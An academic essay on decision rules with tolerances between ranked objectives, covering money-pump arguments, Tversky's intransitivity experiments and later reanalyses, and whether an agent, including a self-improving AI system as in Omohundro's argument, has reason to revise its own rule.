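An agent that follows Tversky's rule satisfies the condition about slightly worse versions if its second objective varies continuously, because a small enough cut in A's second score always leaves the preference unchanged. The agent might not accept even a tiny cut on the first objective, since y is exactly 1 behind z and any further cut makes z win, but the trader only needs to be able to charge on one objective. The agent also prefers keeping z for free to paying for it.

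The series of offers is easy to arrange when the options are just pairs of scores. It might be impossible if an option's identity depended on the alternatives, as it does for Maurice's option of staying at home. Gustafsson replies that Maurice may rationally care about being a coward, so the descriptions of the options should mention cowardice instead of listing the alternatives.

Backward induction is a stronger assumption about software. Wray and colleagues' planner predicts its own choices inconsistently, and a slack agent that re-plans doesn't predict them at all. This lack of prediction protects the slack agent in the Upfront Money Pump. It can keep z until the last offer, so it measures its slack from 4 throughout, refuses to pay, refuses x, and ends with y. A myopic agent does equally well because it sees no reason to pay for what it already holds, so only the agent with foresight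 pays.

The re-planning agent moves from y′ to x′ in the two-offer problem because it satisfies Decision-Tree Separability, the premise that only options the agent can still reach may affect its choice. Once z is out of reach, the agent no longer takes it into account. An agent that kept measuring its slack from z's score of 4 would stop at y′, but it would violate the premise.

Some philosophers object that the agent does nothing wrong by paying, because it can't make its later self refuse x and y and so could never ensure that it kept z for free. Gustafsson accepts that paying seems rational given the agent's preferences but blames those preferences, since only their cycle prevents the agent from securing z.

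The last premise makes the likelihood of meeting such a trader irrelevant. Gustafsson says that the argument isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, so a designer can learn little from it about how much a delivery robot will lose in practice. It is relevant to whether the robot's preferences make sense, if the designer accepts the premises about backward induction and separability.

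### Looking back at past trades

Schick's advice can also mean that the agent should refuse a trade because of the trades it has already made. In Levy's summary, Mr. S. might realize what is happening after two trades and refuse further deals with the head of department.

After two trades, it may be too late for an agent with a tolerance to start refusing. It now holds x′ = (2, 5). If it refuses the trade back, it avoids paying for its original option, but it is left with a loss of 2 on the first objective and has turned down (4, 0.5), which it prefers. A designer who put safety first would probably rather it had completed the round. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent pays at the first offer, so it has no past trades to learn from.

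Gustafsson also objects to letting past options affect later choices. Once z is gone, losing it is a sunk cost, and its past availability is no reason to choose y′ over x′. He considers an apparent counterexample from the economist Mark Machina. A mother can give a treat to only one of her two children, and she doesn't mind which. She tosses a coin, and when it favours Abigail, she prefers to give Abigail the treat, apparently because of something that has already happened. Gustafsson replies that she cares about fairness, so a fair distribution and an unfair one are different outcomes.

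The sunk-cost objection is weaker if the designer meant the tolerance as a limit on the total safety the agent may give up, here one unit. Like the driver with a fixed allowance for tolls, the agent then has good reason to consider how much it has already given up, and at y′ it has given up the whole unit. It only has to remember the minimum first score of 3 that it worked out at the start and treat it as an absolute threshold.

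### Randomizing over the cycle

In another reply, associated with the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, the agent chooses a lottery over the options in the cycle. If x, y and z each have a probability of one third, then compared with any one of them, the lottery is as likely to give the agent something it prefers as something it likes less. Levy similarly suggests that someone facing all the options at once could pick one at random.

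This doesn't work for an agent that judges lotteries by their expected scores. The equal lottery has expected scores of (3, 4), the same as y, so the agent prefers x to it. Other odds don't help. If the expected first score is above 2 but no more than 3, the agent prefers x to the lottery. If it is above 3, the agent prefers y, and if the lottery gives x for certain, the agent prefers z.

An agent that judged lotteries differently might be content with the equal lottery, but it would still face offers made after the draw. Gustafsson has a pump that starts from such a lottery, which he designed against Arif Ahmed's policy of self-regulation. Under this policy, the agent avoids, where possible, any choice that might lead to an outcome it wouldn't have picked from the full set. In the Upfront Money Pump, a self-regulating agent refuses to pay because it would never pick (4, 1.5) over z. Gustafsson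 replies that the proof that refusing the fee is a mistake applies to this agent too.

In the pump against self-regulation, the agent holds the equal lottery over z, x and y. The trader announces that after the draw, the agent can pay a fee of 1 to swap y for z, z for x, or x for y, in each case getting the option it prefers. The fee doesn't reverse any of these preferences, so the agent knows that it will swap. The swaps leave it with the same three options at the same odds, each worth 1 less on the second objective. Before the draw, the trader offers to go away for 0.5, and the agent pays. Ahmed's policy doesn't prevent this, because the agent expects to pay either 0.5 or 1, and it wouldn't have picked either outcome from the full set.

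### Keeping to a plan

McClennen's preferred defence is resolute choice. The agent considers every outcome it could reach, picks an acceptable one, adopts a plan that leads to it and carries out the plan. McClennen assumes there is always an acceptable outcome, but an agent that has only Tversky's pairwise rule finds none among x, y and z. Slack provides an acceptable outcome, so a slack agent can be resolute.

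It is harder to explain why the agent would refuse x′ when it holds y′, since it prefers x′ in a direct comparison. Gustafsson considers several explanations and rejects them all as answers to the money-pump argument:

- The agent might act against its preference. Gustafsson considers it irrational to follow a plan that one would, all things considered, prefer to abandon.
- Adopting the plan might change its preferences. Then it escapes only by giving up the preferences that the argument called irrational.
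- Adopting the plan might make it unable to deviate. That is an extra option, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, and the trader can choose a problem without it or make it too costly.
- The agent might care about steadfastness itself. Gustafsson replies that having adopted a plan is no reason, on its own, to stick to it.
- It might keep to the plan only when it has no preference for deviating. That doesn't help at y′, where it does prefer to deviate.

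McClennen himself admitted in 1997 that he had not found an account of resoluteness that fully satisfied him.

Rabinowicz is more sympathetic to resoluteness, which he regards as a form of self-control that people have to different degrees. He thinks it is desirable but not required by rationality. He suggests that an agent should consider only the plans it expects to carry out. In the two-offer problem, an agent would go for y′ if it could count on itself to stop there, and would otherwise keep z.

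He compares an agent without this control to a family with shared assets. Suppose the wife prefers y to x and x to z, while the husband prefers z to y. A trader can let the wife swap x for y, the husband swap y for z, and the wife swap z for x, charging for each swap. Neither has cyclic preferences or makes an irrational choice. A slack agent that re-plans is in a similar position. At the start it wants to stop at y′, but once it holds y′ it wants x′.

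Self-control is easier to explain in software, where a designer can store the minimum first score of 3 and make the agent apply it until the series is over. By Gustafsson's standards, this changes the agent's preferences, so anyone who proposes it concedes his argument. If the agent makes the change itself, it is a self-revision. The stored minimum still prevents the loss, but the designer has to decide when a series ends. If the agent calculates a new minimum for each task, and each trade counts as a separate task, it will still move from z to y′ to x′.

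### Cycles that nobody exploits

Levy points out that an agent who avoids every pump still has cyclic preferences, so blocking exploitation does not remove whatever is irrational about them. Similarly, David Lewis pointed out that someone vulnerable to a Dutch book has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, even if no bookmaker ever offers the bets.

Gustafsson argued in 2013 that Mr. S.'s cyclic preferences can be shown to be irrational without a trader, because he has no best option among the three jobs. Levy objects that this argument assumes pairwise preferences determine what someone prefers when all three options are available. Slack supports his objection, since a slack agent's pairwise preference for x over y doesn't show that it is dissatisfied with y when z is also available. Levy concludes that neither version of the money pump shows that cyclic preferences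 are irrational.

Rabinowicz also doubts that exploitability proves irrationality, because preferences can have good grounds even if they lose the agent money. He compares them to the beliefs of someone who expects to be brainwashed into doubting a claim that the evidence supports. That person is right to distrust those future beliefs, but a bookmaker can exploit the disagreement between them and the person's present beliefs. Rabinowicz accepts that the comparison is imperfect, because an agent with cyclic preferences doesn't expect its preferences to deteriorate. The comparison fits a re-planning slack agent better, because the agent's later standard lowers the minimum first score from 3 to 2, which is worse by the standard it applies at the start.

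The reason for the tolerance also matters. If the designer decided that one unit of safety was worth giving up, that could justify the move from z to y′, but not ending at x′, which gives up two units.

### Which designs stay exposed

The table shows where four kinds of agent end up when they know the offers in advance. The tolerance is 1, and the fee in the Upfront Money Pump is 0.5. (The myopic agent knows the later offers but ignores them.)

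| Offers | Myopic | Slack, re-planning at each step | Sophisticated | Resolute, with slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two offers from z | (2, 5) | (2, 5) | (4, 2) | (3, 3.5) |
| Ten descending offers | (0, 20) | (0, 20) | (10, 0) | (9, 2) |
| Standard pump | (4, 0.5) | (3, 3.5) | (3, 3.5) | (3, 3.5) |
| Pump with repeated offers | (4, 0.5) | (2, 5) | (4, 0.5) | (3, 3.5) |
| Upfront Money Pump | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (4, 1.5) | (3, 4) |
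| Centipede | (4, 2) | (3, 4) | (4, 2) | (3, 4) |

The re-planning agent does well in the standard pump because the trade back to a first score of 4 is still to come when it holds y′. It therefore measures its slack from 4 and stays where it is. When the trader repeats refused offers, the agent can take y′ at the first offer and refuse the second. By the third offer, a first score of 4 is out of reach, and it takes x′. (It could have avoided this by waiting until the last offer before trading for y′.)

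If the trader conceals later offers, even an agent that always applies slack to the whole menu is vulnerable. Rabinowicz describes a pump that works on any agent whose choice from a large menu changes when the menu shrinks, whether or not its pairwise preferences are cyclic. Suppose a slack agent holds y = (3, 4) and the trader offers only x, for a fee of 0.5. The agent accepts and holds (2, 5.5). The trader then offers a free switch to y or z, which are worth (3, 3.5) and (4, 1.5) after the fee. With z on the menu, the agent's slack no longer covers x, so it switches back to y. The agent has paid 0.5 to end up with the option it started with, and the trader still has z.

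A sophisticated agent would refuse x if it knew what was coming. But it too applies its tolerance afresh at each choice, to the outcomes it expects from its next move. In the Upfront Money Pump, it could still keep z but predicts that it won't, so it compares paying to be left alone with ending up with x.

The resolute agent measures its tolerance once, from the best first score available at the start. In every row of the table, it ends within 1 of that score and never pays for something it could have kept for free. Agents with an absolute threshold or fixed bins have no preference cycle for these pumps to exploit. Only designs that measure the tolerance again from whatever outcomes still seem open remain exposed. Reducing the tolerance doesn't protect them, since a trader can offer a longer series of smaller steps.

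## What people do when their tolerances produce cycles

Unlike the agents in the money pumps, people don't apply their rule the same way every time. Someone who faces the same two options twenty times may choose one twelve times and the other eight, so an experimenter looking for a preference cycle has to decide what counts as a preference. Tversky counted a person as preferring A to B if the person chose A more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time.

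Earlier experiments had tested this condition and found no significant violations. Tversky designed his options so that violations should appear if people were using a lexicographic semiorder.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky's first experiment used five gambles. Each paid a fixed sum if a spinner stopped on the black part of a disc, and nothing otherwise.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
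|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the payoff as a number but the chance of winning only as the size of a black sector, which differed by 15 degrees between neighbouring gambles. Tversky expected some people to ignore such a small difference and choose the gamble that paid 25 cents more, but to choose e over a because e's chance of winning was clearly better.

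To find such people, he screened 18 Harvard undergraduates on the four neighbouring pairs and the pair a and e, showing each pair three times. Eight students chose the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and also chose e over a. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. At the end of each session, they played for real money one of the gambles they had chosen.

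The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky had predicted. His statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of them. The same kind of test rejected the lexicographic semiorder for only one.

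The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles, as the theory implies. Tversky gave 36 other students three sets of gambles in a single session. With the original set, 13 students met the screening criterion, compared with 6 when he doubled the steps in probability and 8 when he cut the steps in payoff from 25 cents to 10.

### Tversky's college applicants

In the second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose which of two college applicants to admit. Each applicant had percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. The students were told that intellectual ability would naturally matter most and that the ranks might not be perfectly reliable. They therefore started with a ranking of objectives and a reason for tolerance.

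Tversky again began with a screening session, this time with ten applicants. The more able an applicant was, the lower the applicant's other two ranks were. He kept the 15 students who mostly chose by the other two ranks when applicants were close in ability and mostly by ability when they were far apart. From each student's choices he estimated a tolerance, the gap in ability that best separated the two kinds of choice. For one student it was 9 percentile points. He then made up new sets of five applicants, spaced so that the gap in ability between neighbours was within a student's tolerance and the gap between the most distant pairs was outside it.

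About two weeks later, the 15 students chose three times between each pair in their new set. They chose the less able applicant 140 times out of 180 across the four neighbouring pairs, and twice out of 45 when choosing between the two applicants at the ends of the set.

Even a person with transitive preferences will show some cycles over three repetitions, because they may choose differently each time when two options are close. Tversky estimated that 19.9% of all triples of applicants would be intransitive if weak stochastic transitivity held, and 30.2% if the students used a lexicographic semiorder. He observed 30.7%.

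### What the screening allows

Tversky picked his participants because they had already shown the pattern he was looking for. The screening doesn't undermine a finding about any one of them, because he tested them on new choices, and someone who had passed by luck would have no tendency to repeat the pattern. But eight screened students can't show how common cycles are. Tversky wanted to know whether reliable cycles could be produced at all, and under what conditions, and he said he wasn't asking whether human preferences are transitive in general.

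The applicant experiment is an even worse guide to how often people meet cycles in ordinary life, because Tversky chose the options to fit each student's tolerance. A trader who knew a customer's rule would choose options the same way.

### How changing preferences can imitate a cycle

Researchers dispute whether even the eight gamblers had cyclic preferences, partly on statistical grounds. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong reference distribution for a hypothesis made up of inequalities. With the right one, they found a significant violation for only one participant. According to *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), more accurate methods developed since then give a count of three.

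A deeper objection is that majority choices can form a cycle when no single choice comes from a cyclic preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of an academic adviser who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place nearer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building each day. Her rankings, from nearest to farthest, are:

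- Monday: alumni centre, library, coffee shop
- Wednesday: library, coffee shop, alumni centre
- Friday: coffee shop, alumni centre, library

Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. The student concludes that her preferences are cyclic, but on any given day she ranks the three places by distance, with no cycle. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with the days of the week in place of the voters.

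Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so however someone's rankings vary, the three percentages can't add up to more than 200. The adviser's add up to exactly 200. If another adviser made the same three choices 90%, 90% and 30% of the time, the total would be 210, and no mixture of transitive rankings could produce it.

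For Tversky's first participant, the percentages of choices of a over c, c over e and e over a add up to 215. This is over the limit, but it could easily be chance with only 20 choices per pair. Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of the eight participants exceeded the limit somewhere, but only one of them by a statistically significant amount.

Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, again with 20 choices per pair. One set of gambles matched Tversky's, with the payoffs raised for inflation. A second had equal expected values, to make the choices harder, and a third offered prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. One student significantly exceeded the limit in both cash sets, and none did in the third. They conclude that there is little evidence for intransitive preferences.

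That conclusion is probably too strong, because someone whose preferences really are cyclic can pass their test. Suppose a person choosing among x = (2, 6), y = (3, 4) and z = (4, 2) has a tolerance of 1 half the time and no tolerance the other half. They choose x over y 50% of the time, y over z 50% of the time, and z over x always. These percentages add up to 200, which is within the limit, even though the person's preferences form a cycle half the time. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture including intransitive preferences might fit the same data.

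The mixture explanation also needs some odd rankings when the options lie along a trade-off. If someone chooses a over c more than half the time and e over a more than half the time, both preferences must sometimes hold at once, and a transitive ranking then puts e first, a second and c last. For the adviser, such a ranking is just a fact about the campus, but for the gambles it means preferring both extremes to the compromise between them. People may sometimes do that, but a tolerance that only drifted between very small and very large would never produce it. With a very small tolerance, a person ranks the gambles by probability, and with a very large one by payoff, and c comes in the middle both times.

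### How common cyclic choosers are

In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) tested far more people with far fewer repetitions. They gave Tversky's gambles to 417 students, and the same gambles with prizes a hundred times larger to another 327. The chances of winning were shown as numbers, and each student saw every pair twice, with the positions swapped the second time.

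The repetition makes it possible to estimate how often people choose by mistake. If a person picks the option they don't prefer with probability e, independently each time, they will give different answers to the same question with probability 2e(1 − e). For example, if 32% of people switch, e is 0.2. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated the error rate for each pair in this way, then used it to work out from the observed answers how many people had each pattern of true preferences. They did not have to assume anything about whether those preferences were transitive.

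For the gambles a, c and e, they estimated that about 5% of the first group and 1% of the second had truly cyclic preferences. Some of those cycles ran in the opposite direction to Tversky's. Most people preferred whichever gamble had the better chance of winning.

The estimate from these three gambles misses some tolerances, though. A student who ignores a difference of 1/24 but not one of 2/24 has a cycle among a, b and c but ranks a, c and e by probability. Such a student would meet Tversky's own screening criterion, which uses the complete patterns. In the first group 7.6% met it, and in the second 9.3%. In Tversky's unscreened group of 36, the figure was 36%, and two later replications by other researchers had found about the same.

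Birnbaum and Gutierrez suspected that the pie charts made the difference. In a second experiment, with 321 students and 340 people recruited online, some participants saw only pie charts and others saw pie charts with the percentages printed on them. The estimated share with a true cycle among a, c and e was 5.8% with pie charts alone. When the percentages were printed, it was 1.8% among students and 1.1% among online recruits. Of those who saw only pie charts, 17% of the students and about 27% of the online recruits met the screening criterion.

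Some of the cycles may arise because people can't see the difference between two similar discs. This would be a tolerance in perception, like that of Luce's coffee drinker, and it would disappear once the numbers were printed. A designer who builds a slack into software is instead adopting a policy of ignoring differences that can be seen. The applicant experiment is some evidence that people also ignore differences they can see, since the students had been told that the scores were unreliable. But those profiles were also graphs, and Tversky thought that this made small differences in ability harder to judge.

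### Whether people use the rule at all

A person can have cyclic preferences without following a lexicographic semiorder, since rules that weigh every difference can also produce cycles. Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, tested the lexicographic semiorder itself, allowing for the possibility that people consider a gamble's features in any order and with any tolerances.

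One test, with 238 students, used the rule's strict priority beyond the tolerance. Consider these two choices:

- a 10% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, or a 10% chance of $98 and otherwise $20
- a 99% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, or a 10% chance of $22 and otherwise $20

Someone who compares the worst outcomes first, and counts $20 as a large enough difference, must take the second gamble both times. Birnbaum estimated, after allowing for errors, that 93% preferred it in the first choice but only 10% in the second. These two choices don't rule out people who compare another feature first, so he included similar pairs for the chance of winning and for the best outcome. Of the 119 students who gave the same answers in both rounds of the test, 96 matched the predictions of a model in which all the features are weighed together. Only 15 matched any of the 480 versions of the lexicographic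 semiorder he considered.

Birnbaum also tested whether two small disadvantages can add up. The 242 students chose between a risky gamble and a safer one, and 11% initially took the safer one. This rose to 33% when he made the risky gamble's top prize much less likely, and to 22% when he instead lowered the worst outcomes in a way that favoured the safer gamble. When he made both changes, 79% took the safer gamble. No lexicographic semiorder allows a person to switch only when both changes are made, because each feature either decides the choice or has no effect on it.

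In the last of these tests, 153 students chose between a gamble paying $95 or $5 and one paying $55 or $20. The chance of the larger prize was always the same in both gambles, so under a lexicographic semiorder it could not affect the choice. But as that chance rose from 1% to 99%, the share choosing the $55 gamble fell from 83% to 17%. This result also counts against Tversky's additive difference model, in which a feature that is equal in both options contributes nothing.

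Birnbaum rejects lexicographic semiorders as a description of how people make risky decisions, and the rule does seem to fail as a general account of gambling. His tests are weaker evidence about near-ties, where Tversky thought people might use the rule as a shortcut, because most of them set one feature against large changes in the others. Few people who overlooked a fifteen-degree slice of a disc would also ignore a 99% chance of $100. However, of the 37 students in Birnbaum and Gutierrez's pie-chart experiment who met Tversky's criterion, 26 consistently responded to a probability that was the same in both gambles. Most of the students who looked intransitive were therefore not following the rule throughout.

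Ranyard and colleagues reach a conclusion more favourable to Tversky. They reanalysed his gambling data and four replications, comparing transitive models with two that allow cycles. One applies a tolerance with some randomness and includes a version of the lexicographic semiorder. The other weighs the difference in probability against the difference in payoff. For two thirds of the participants for whom the models made predictions, one of the two models that allow cycles fitted well, and better than the alternatives, in a form that violates weak stochastic transitivity. For about a fifth of all participants, the weighing model was significantly better than the tolerance model.

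This is compatible with the earlier results, because rival models can fit the same data. Ranyard and colleagues point out that for five of Tversky's eight participants, researchers have found both a transitive and an intransitive model that fit. Twenty choices per pair are often too few to distinguish between them. In a later analysis, Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober measured the strength of the evidence for each side instead of testing only whether transitivity could be rejected. They found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of the eight participants, and against any mixture of transitive rankings for three.

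A minority of people probably have real preference cycles when options are closely spaced and differences are hard to see. It is less clear which rule they use.

### What people say when they find out

Tversky's interviews with his participants suggest that people can follow a cyclic rule for weeks without noticing. One gambler described his method almost exactly as a lexicographic semiorder. He took the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. Asked whether this might make his preferences intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." When Tversky explained transitivity to the gamblers, they said they had paid it no special attention but were almost certain their preferences satisfied it.

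None of the students in the applicant experiment had noticed any intransitivity either. A few emphatically denied that it was possible and asked to see the record. One student, shown his own cycle, said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the lexicographic semiorder to him, he called it a reasonable way to choose and said he had probably made some decisions that way. He apparently did not see that this rule had led to his cycle.

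The interviews came at the end of the experiment, so they show what people said but not what they would have changed. Other experiments have given people the chance to change their choices. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded against people who chose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. After losing money this way, participants largely stopped making these inconsistent choices. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), asked people which general rules they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose among lotteries and pointed out any conflicts. Many people revised their choices to fit the rules. Neither experiment was about tolerances, and someone who stops making a losing trade may have learned only to avoid that trade.

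People's reactions are also weak evidence about what anyone ought to do. A student may give up a choice he had good reason to make because he is embarrassed in front of an experimenter, or stand by his choices because he hasn't understood the problem. People's reactions don't predict what a machine would do either. A program with a tolerance won't be embarrassed by a cycle, and it won't find one unless its designer has given it some way to examine its own choices.

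The student who thought he had made a mistake somewhere would also have had trouble saying where. Take the cycle in which x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. Reversing any one of the three choices removes it, but each reversal leaves a different ranking:

| Choice reversed | New ranking | A rule that gives this ranking |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | y, z, x | an absolute threshold of 3 |
| y over z | z, x, y | bins 2 wide, with edges at the even numbers |
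| z over x | x, y, z | a tolerance of 2 |

Each repair changes only one choice and makes a different option the best of the three. The rule that produced the cycle supports all three original choices equally, so a person who wants to correct the mistake needs some other reason to give one up.

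## Whether the agent has reason to revise its own rule

The prospect of exploitation might give the agent a reason to revise its rule. An agent that foresees a loss from its rule and can rewrite it seems to have a motive to do so. The change is a self-revision if the agent makes it by its present standards, and the successor rule is the rule the agent would have afterwards.

The argument for self-revision has four premises:

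- The agent foresees situations in which its rule would lose it something.
- It judges possible changes by the preferences it has now.
- It can change its rule, and this costs less than staying out of those situations.
- Some successor rule would do better by its present preferences.

The best-known version concerns self-improving machines. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that such systems will tend to represent their goals as utility functions and to approximate rational economic behaviour. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), which is based on that paper, gives the example of someone with cyclic preferences among three cities, who wastes time and energy driving in circles. Competitors and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that someone is already exploiting, but a system that can examine its own structure can look for every possible weakness. Omohundro expects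 it to remove them all if that doesn't take too many resources.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) argues against cyclic preferences with a money pump on pizza toppings, in which someone pays a penny and ends up with the slice they started with. He adds that the argument doesn't determine which consistent ordering to adopt. Three toppings have at least six, and any of them would avoid the loss.

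This leaves open which repair an agent with ranked objectives should choose, because the possible repairs differ in how well they protect the top objective. The agent also has to choose among them using the tolerance that caused the problem.

### Successors for the two-offer problem

The two-offer problem is small enough to work through. The agent ends with z = (4, 2) if it makes no trade, y′ = (3, 3.5) after one and x′ = (2, 5) after two. Suppose an agent with a tolerance of 1 reviews its rule the evening before and knows that, without a change, it will judge each offer alone. What each successor would do follows from the definitions of the rules, not from a published experiment:

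- With no revision, the agent accepts both offers and ends with x′.
- With exact priority, it keeps z.
- With a tolerance measured once, from the best first score available at the start, it won't go below 3, so it ends with y′.
- With an absolute threshold of 3, it also ends with y′.

If the agent applies its slack to all three outcomes together, it chooses y′, as before. So it has reason to revise its rule and pick one of the two successors that lead to y′.

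A weighted sum doesn't help, because no weight makes y′ the only best option. Its scores are exactly halfway between those of x′ and z. With a weight of 1.5 on the first objective, all three options total 8. With a higher weight z has the highest total, and with a lower one x′ does.

A more complex utility function could pick y′. For example, the agent could cap the first score at 3, multiply it by 10 and add the second score, which gives 32 for z, 33.5 for y′ and 25 for x′. But this is the absolute threshold written as a single number, and the designer or the agent would have to know that 3 was the right cap. In this problem, the pressure to revise gives the agent a reason to fix the point from which it measures its tolerance, but no reason to adopt exact priority and no special reason to adopt a single utility function.

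### Reviewing one candidate at a time

The result changes if the agent compares successor rules in pairs, because the rules then form the same cycle as the options. Keeping the current rule beats adopting the tolerance measured once, because x′ is within 1 of y′ on the first objective and better on the second. Adopting the tolerance measured once beats adopting exact priority, because y′ is within 1 of z on the first objective and better on the second. Adopting exact priority beats keeping the current rule, because z leads x′ by 2 on the first objective.

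So if the agent's only alternative to its current rule is to measure its tolerance once, it will keep its current rule. If the only alternative is exact priority, it will switch to that and end with z. It will choose to measure its tolerance once, which leads to y′, only when exact priority is also available, even though it doesn't choose exact priority.

An agent that has only Tversky's pairwise rule has no best successor. Before it can revise that rule, it needs a method for choosing among three options, and adopting such a method would already change the rule.

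The cycle wouldn't necessarily keep the agent revising forever. Once the agent has adopted exact priority, it judges by that rule and doesn't want to change again. But if it has only drafted its next rule and still judges alternatives by the old one, someone could charge it for each change to the draft until it was back at the draft it started with.

Whether the agent sees reason to revise also depends on how it forecasts its own behaviour. An agent that re-plans at each step expects to stop at y′ anyway, so it sees no gain from revising, although it will go on to x′. A sophisticated agent correctly expects to keep z. It prefers the y′ it would get by measuring its tolerance once, so it revises. This is a clearer case for self-revision than the myopic one, since the agent needs only one comparison to see the benefit.

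### What a revision is worth

The sophisticated agent can get z without revising its rule, by staying away from the trader. It will therefore accept a loss on the second objective to make the revision as long as the loss is less than 1.5, the amount by which y′ beats z. It will refuse any loss on the first objective, because y′ is already at the edge of the tolerance.

The myopic agent may be unable to refuse an offer to revise its rule. Suppose it will end with x′ unless it pays for a revision, which would let it choose between the other successors. The best score on the first objective is then 4, which rules out x′ however much the alternatives lose on the second. The agent would give up 100 on the second objective to avoid losing 2 on the first. A supplier of new rules could therefore exploit the agent more profitably than the trader could.

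The argument also has to allow for the chance that the trader never comes. Suppose the agent judges successors by their expected scores and thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance of meeting the two offers. If no trader comes, it keeps z.

| Successor | Expected scores if the series is the two offers | Expected scores if it is the full pump |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | (3.8, 2.3) | (4, 1.85) |
| Exact priority | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
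| Tolerance measured once | (3.9, 2.15) | (3.9, 2.15) |

The full pump adds a third trade that returns the agent to z less its fees, (4, 0.5). In both columns, all three successors are within 1 of each other on the first objective, so the second objective determines the choice. The agent revises its rule when it faces the full pump. It keeps its rule when it faces the two offers, because an expected loss of 0.2 on the first objective is well within its tolerance. It would revise only if the chance of meeting the two offers were above one half.

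Any chance of the full pump gives the agent enough reason to revise its rule, even though it would lose only some of the lower objective. With the two offers it would lose 2 on the objective that is supposed to come first, yet it disregards them unless they are more likely than not. The designer would probably want the agent to treat these two risks the other way round.

The existence of a money pump is therefore not enough to support Omohundro's claim that a system will remove every possible weakness. An exploiter may find it easier to lie to the agent or take advantage of its ignorance of prices, and a consistent ranking doesn't protect against either. Companies also continue to use boards that decide by majority vote, even though these are open to Condorcet's voting paradox.

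### Other problems, other successors

A successor that does well in one problem may do badly in another. The next table adds the ten descending offers from (10, 0) to (0, 20) and a single choice between x = (2, 6) and y = (3, 4).

| Successor | Two offers | Ten descending offers | x or y |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | (2, 5) | (0, 20) | x |
| Exact priority | (4, 2) | (10, 0) | y |
| Absolute threshold of 3 | (3, 3.5) | (3, 14) | y |
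| Weighted sum, 1.5 on the first objective | tie | (0, 20) | x |
| Tolerance measured once | (3, 3.5) | (9, 2) | x |

The absolute threshold handles the two offers well only because 3 happens to be the right number there. It is far too low for the descending series. It also changes a choice that involves no series of trades. A successor with this threshold would give up any amount of the second objective to swap x for y, even though the original agent prefers x to y. Exact priority has the same drawback.

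The tolerance measured once does not have this disadvantage. In a single choice, an agent using it chooses exactly as it does now under slack. In a longer series, the agent aims for the outcome that slack would select from the complete list of final outcomes. If the series is finite, the agent knows all of it, and the offers don't depend on which rule the agent adopts, no successor rule can do better by that standard, however the options are spaced.

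It also means that the pressure to revise can end well before the agent adopts a utility function. An agent that measures its tolerance once still picks y from {x, y, z} and x from {x, y}, and no ranking of the options by a single number allows both choices.

However, the agent has to fix its reference point for the whole period it is reviewing. Suppose it expects ten two-offer problems, starting with a new z each time, and cares about its total scores. It would end with (20, 50) if it kept its current rule, (30, 35) if it measured its tolerance once in each problem, and (40, 20) if it followed exact priority. A total tolerance of 1 rules out the first two, so among these three candidates it adopts exact priority. It could do slightly better with a rule that allows one sacrifice of 1 across all ten problems, which would give (39, 21.5). If the agent's tolerance is a limit on lifetime losses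 and its successors can only apply it afresh in each task, the pressure to revise favours removing the tolerance altogether.

### Whether exact priority would survive

Omohundro's version goes further than removing cycles. He cites the expected utility theorem, which he summarises as the claim that any agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility or be vulnerable to exploitation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences are complete, transitive, independent and continuous will choose as if it maximizes expected utility. Their theorem doesn't mention exploitation, so Omohundro's claim requires a further argument that violating each condition exposes the agent to a loss.

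Exact priority satisfies all of these conditions except continuity, and the usual argument is weaker for continuity. An agent with exact priority may give up a fixed amount of the second objective for an arbitrarily small reduction in risk on the first. The sacrifice can be large, but the agent gets something it ranks higher in return, so it hasn't suffered a sure loss by its own standards. Money pumps therefore give an agent with strictly ranked objectives no clear reason to turn them into a weighted sum, and its reasons for changing its rule come from the tolerance.

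### Whether an inconsistent agent should want consistency

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the view that arguments like Yudkowsky's describe a real pressure on agents. In Grace's example, a software assistant arranges a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 a week for a membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. If the assistant prefers having money to wasting it, that preference gives it a reason to change its overall policy.

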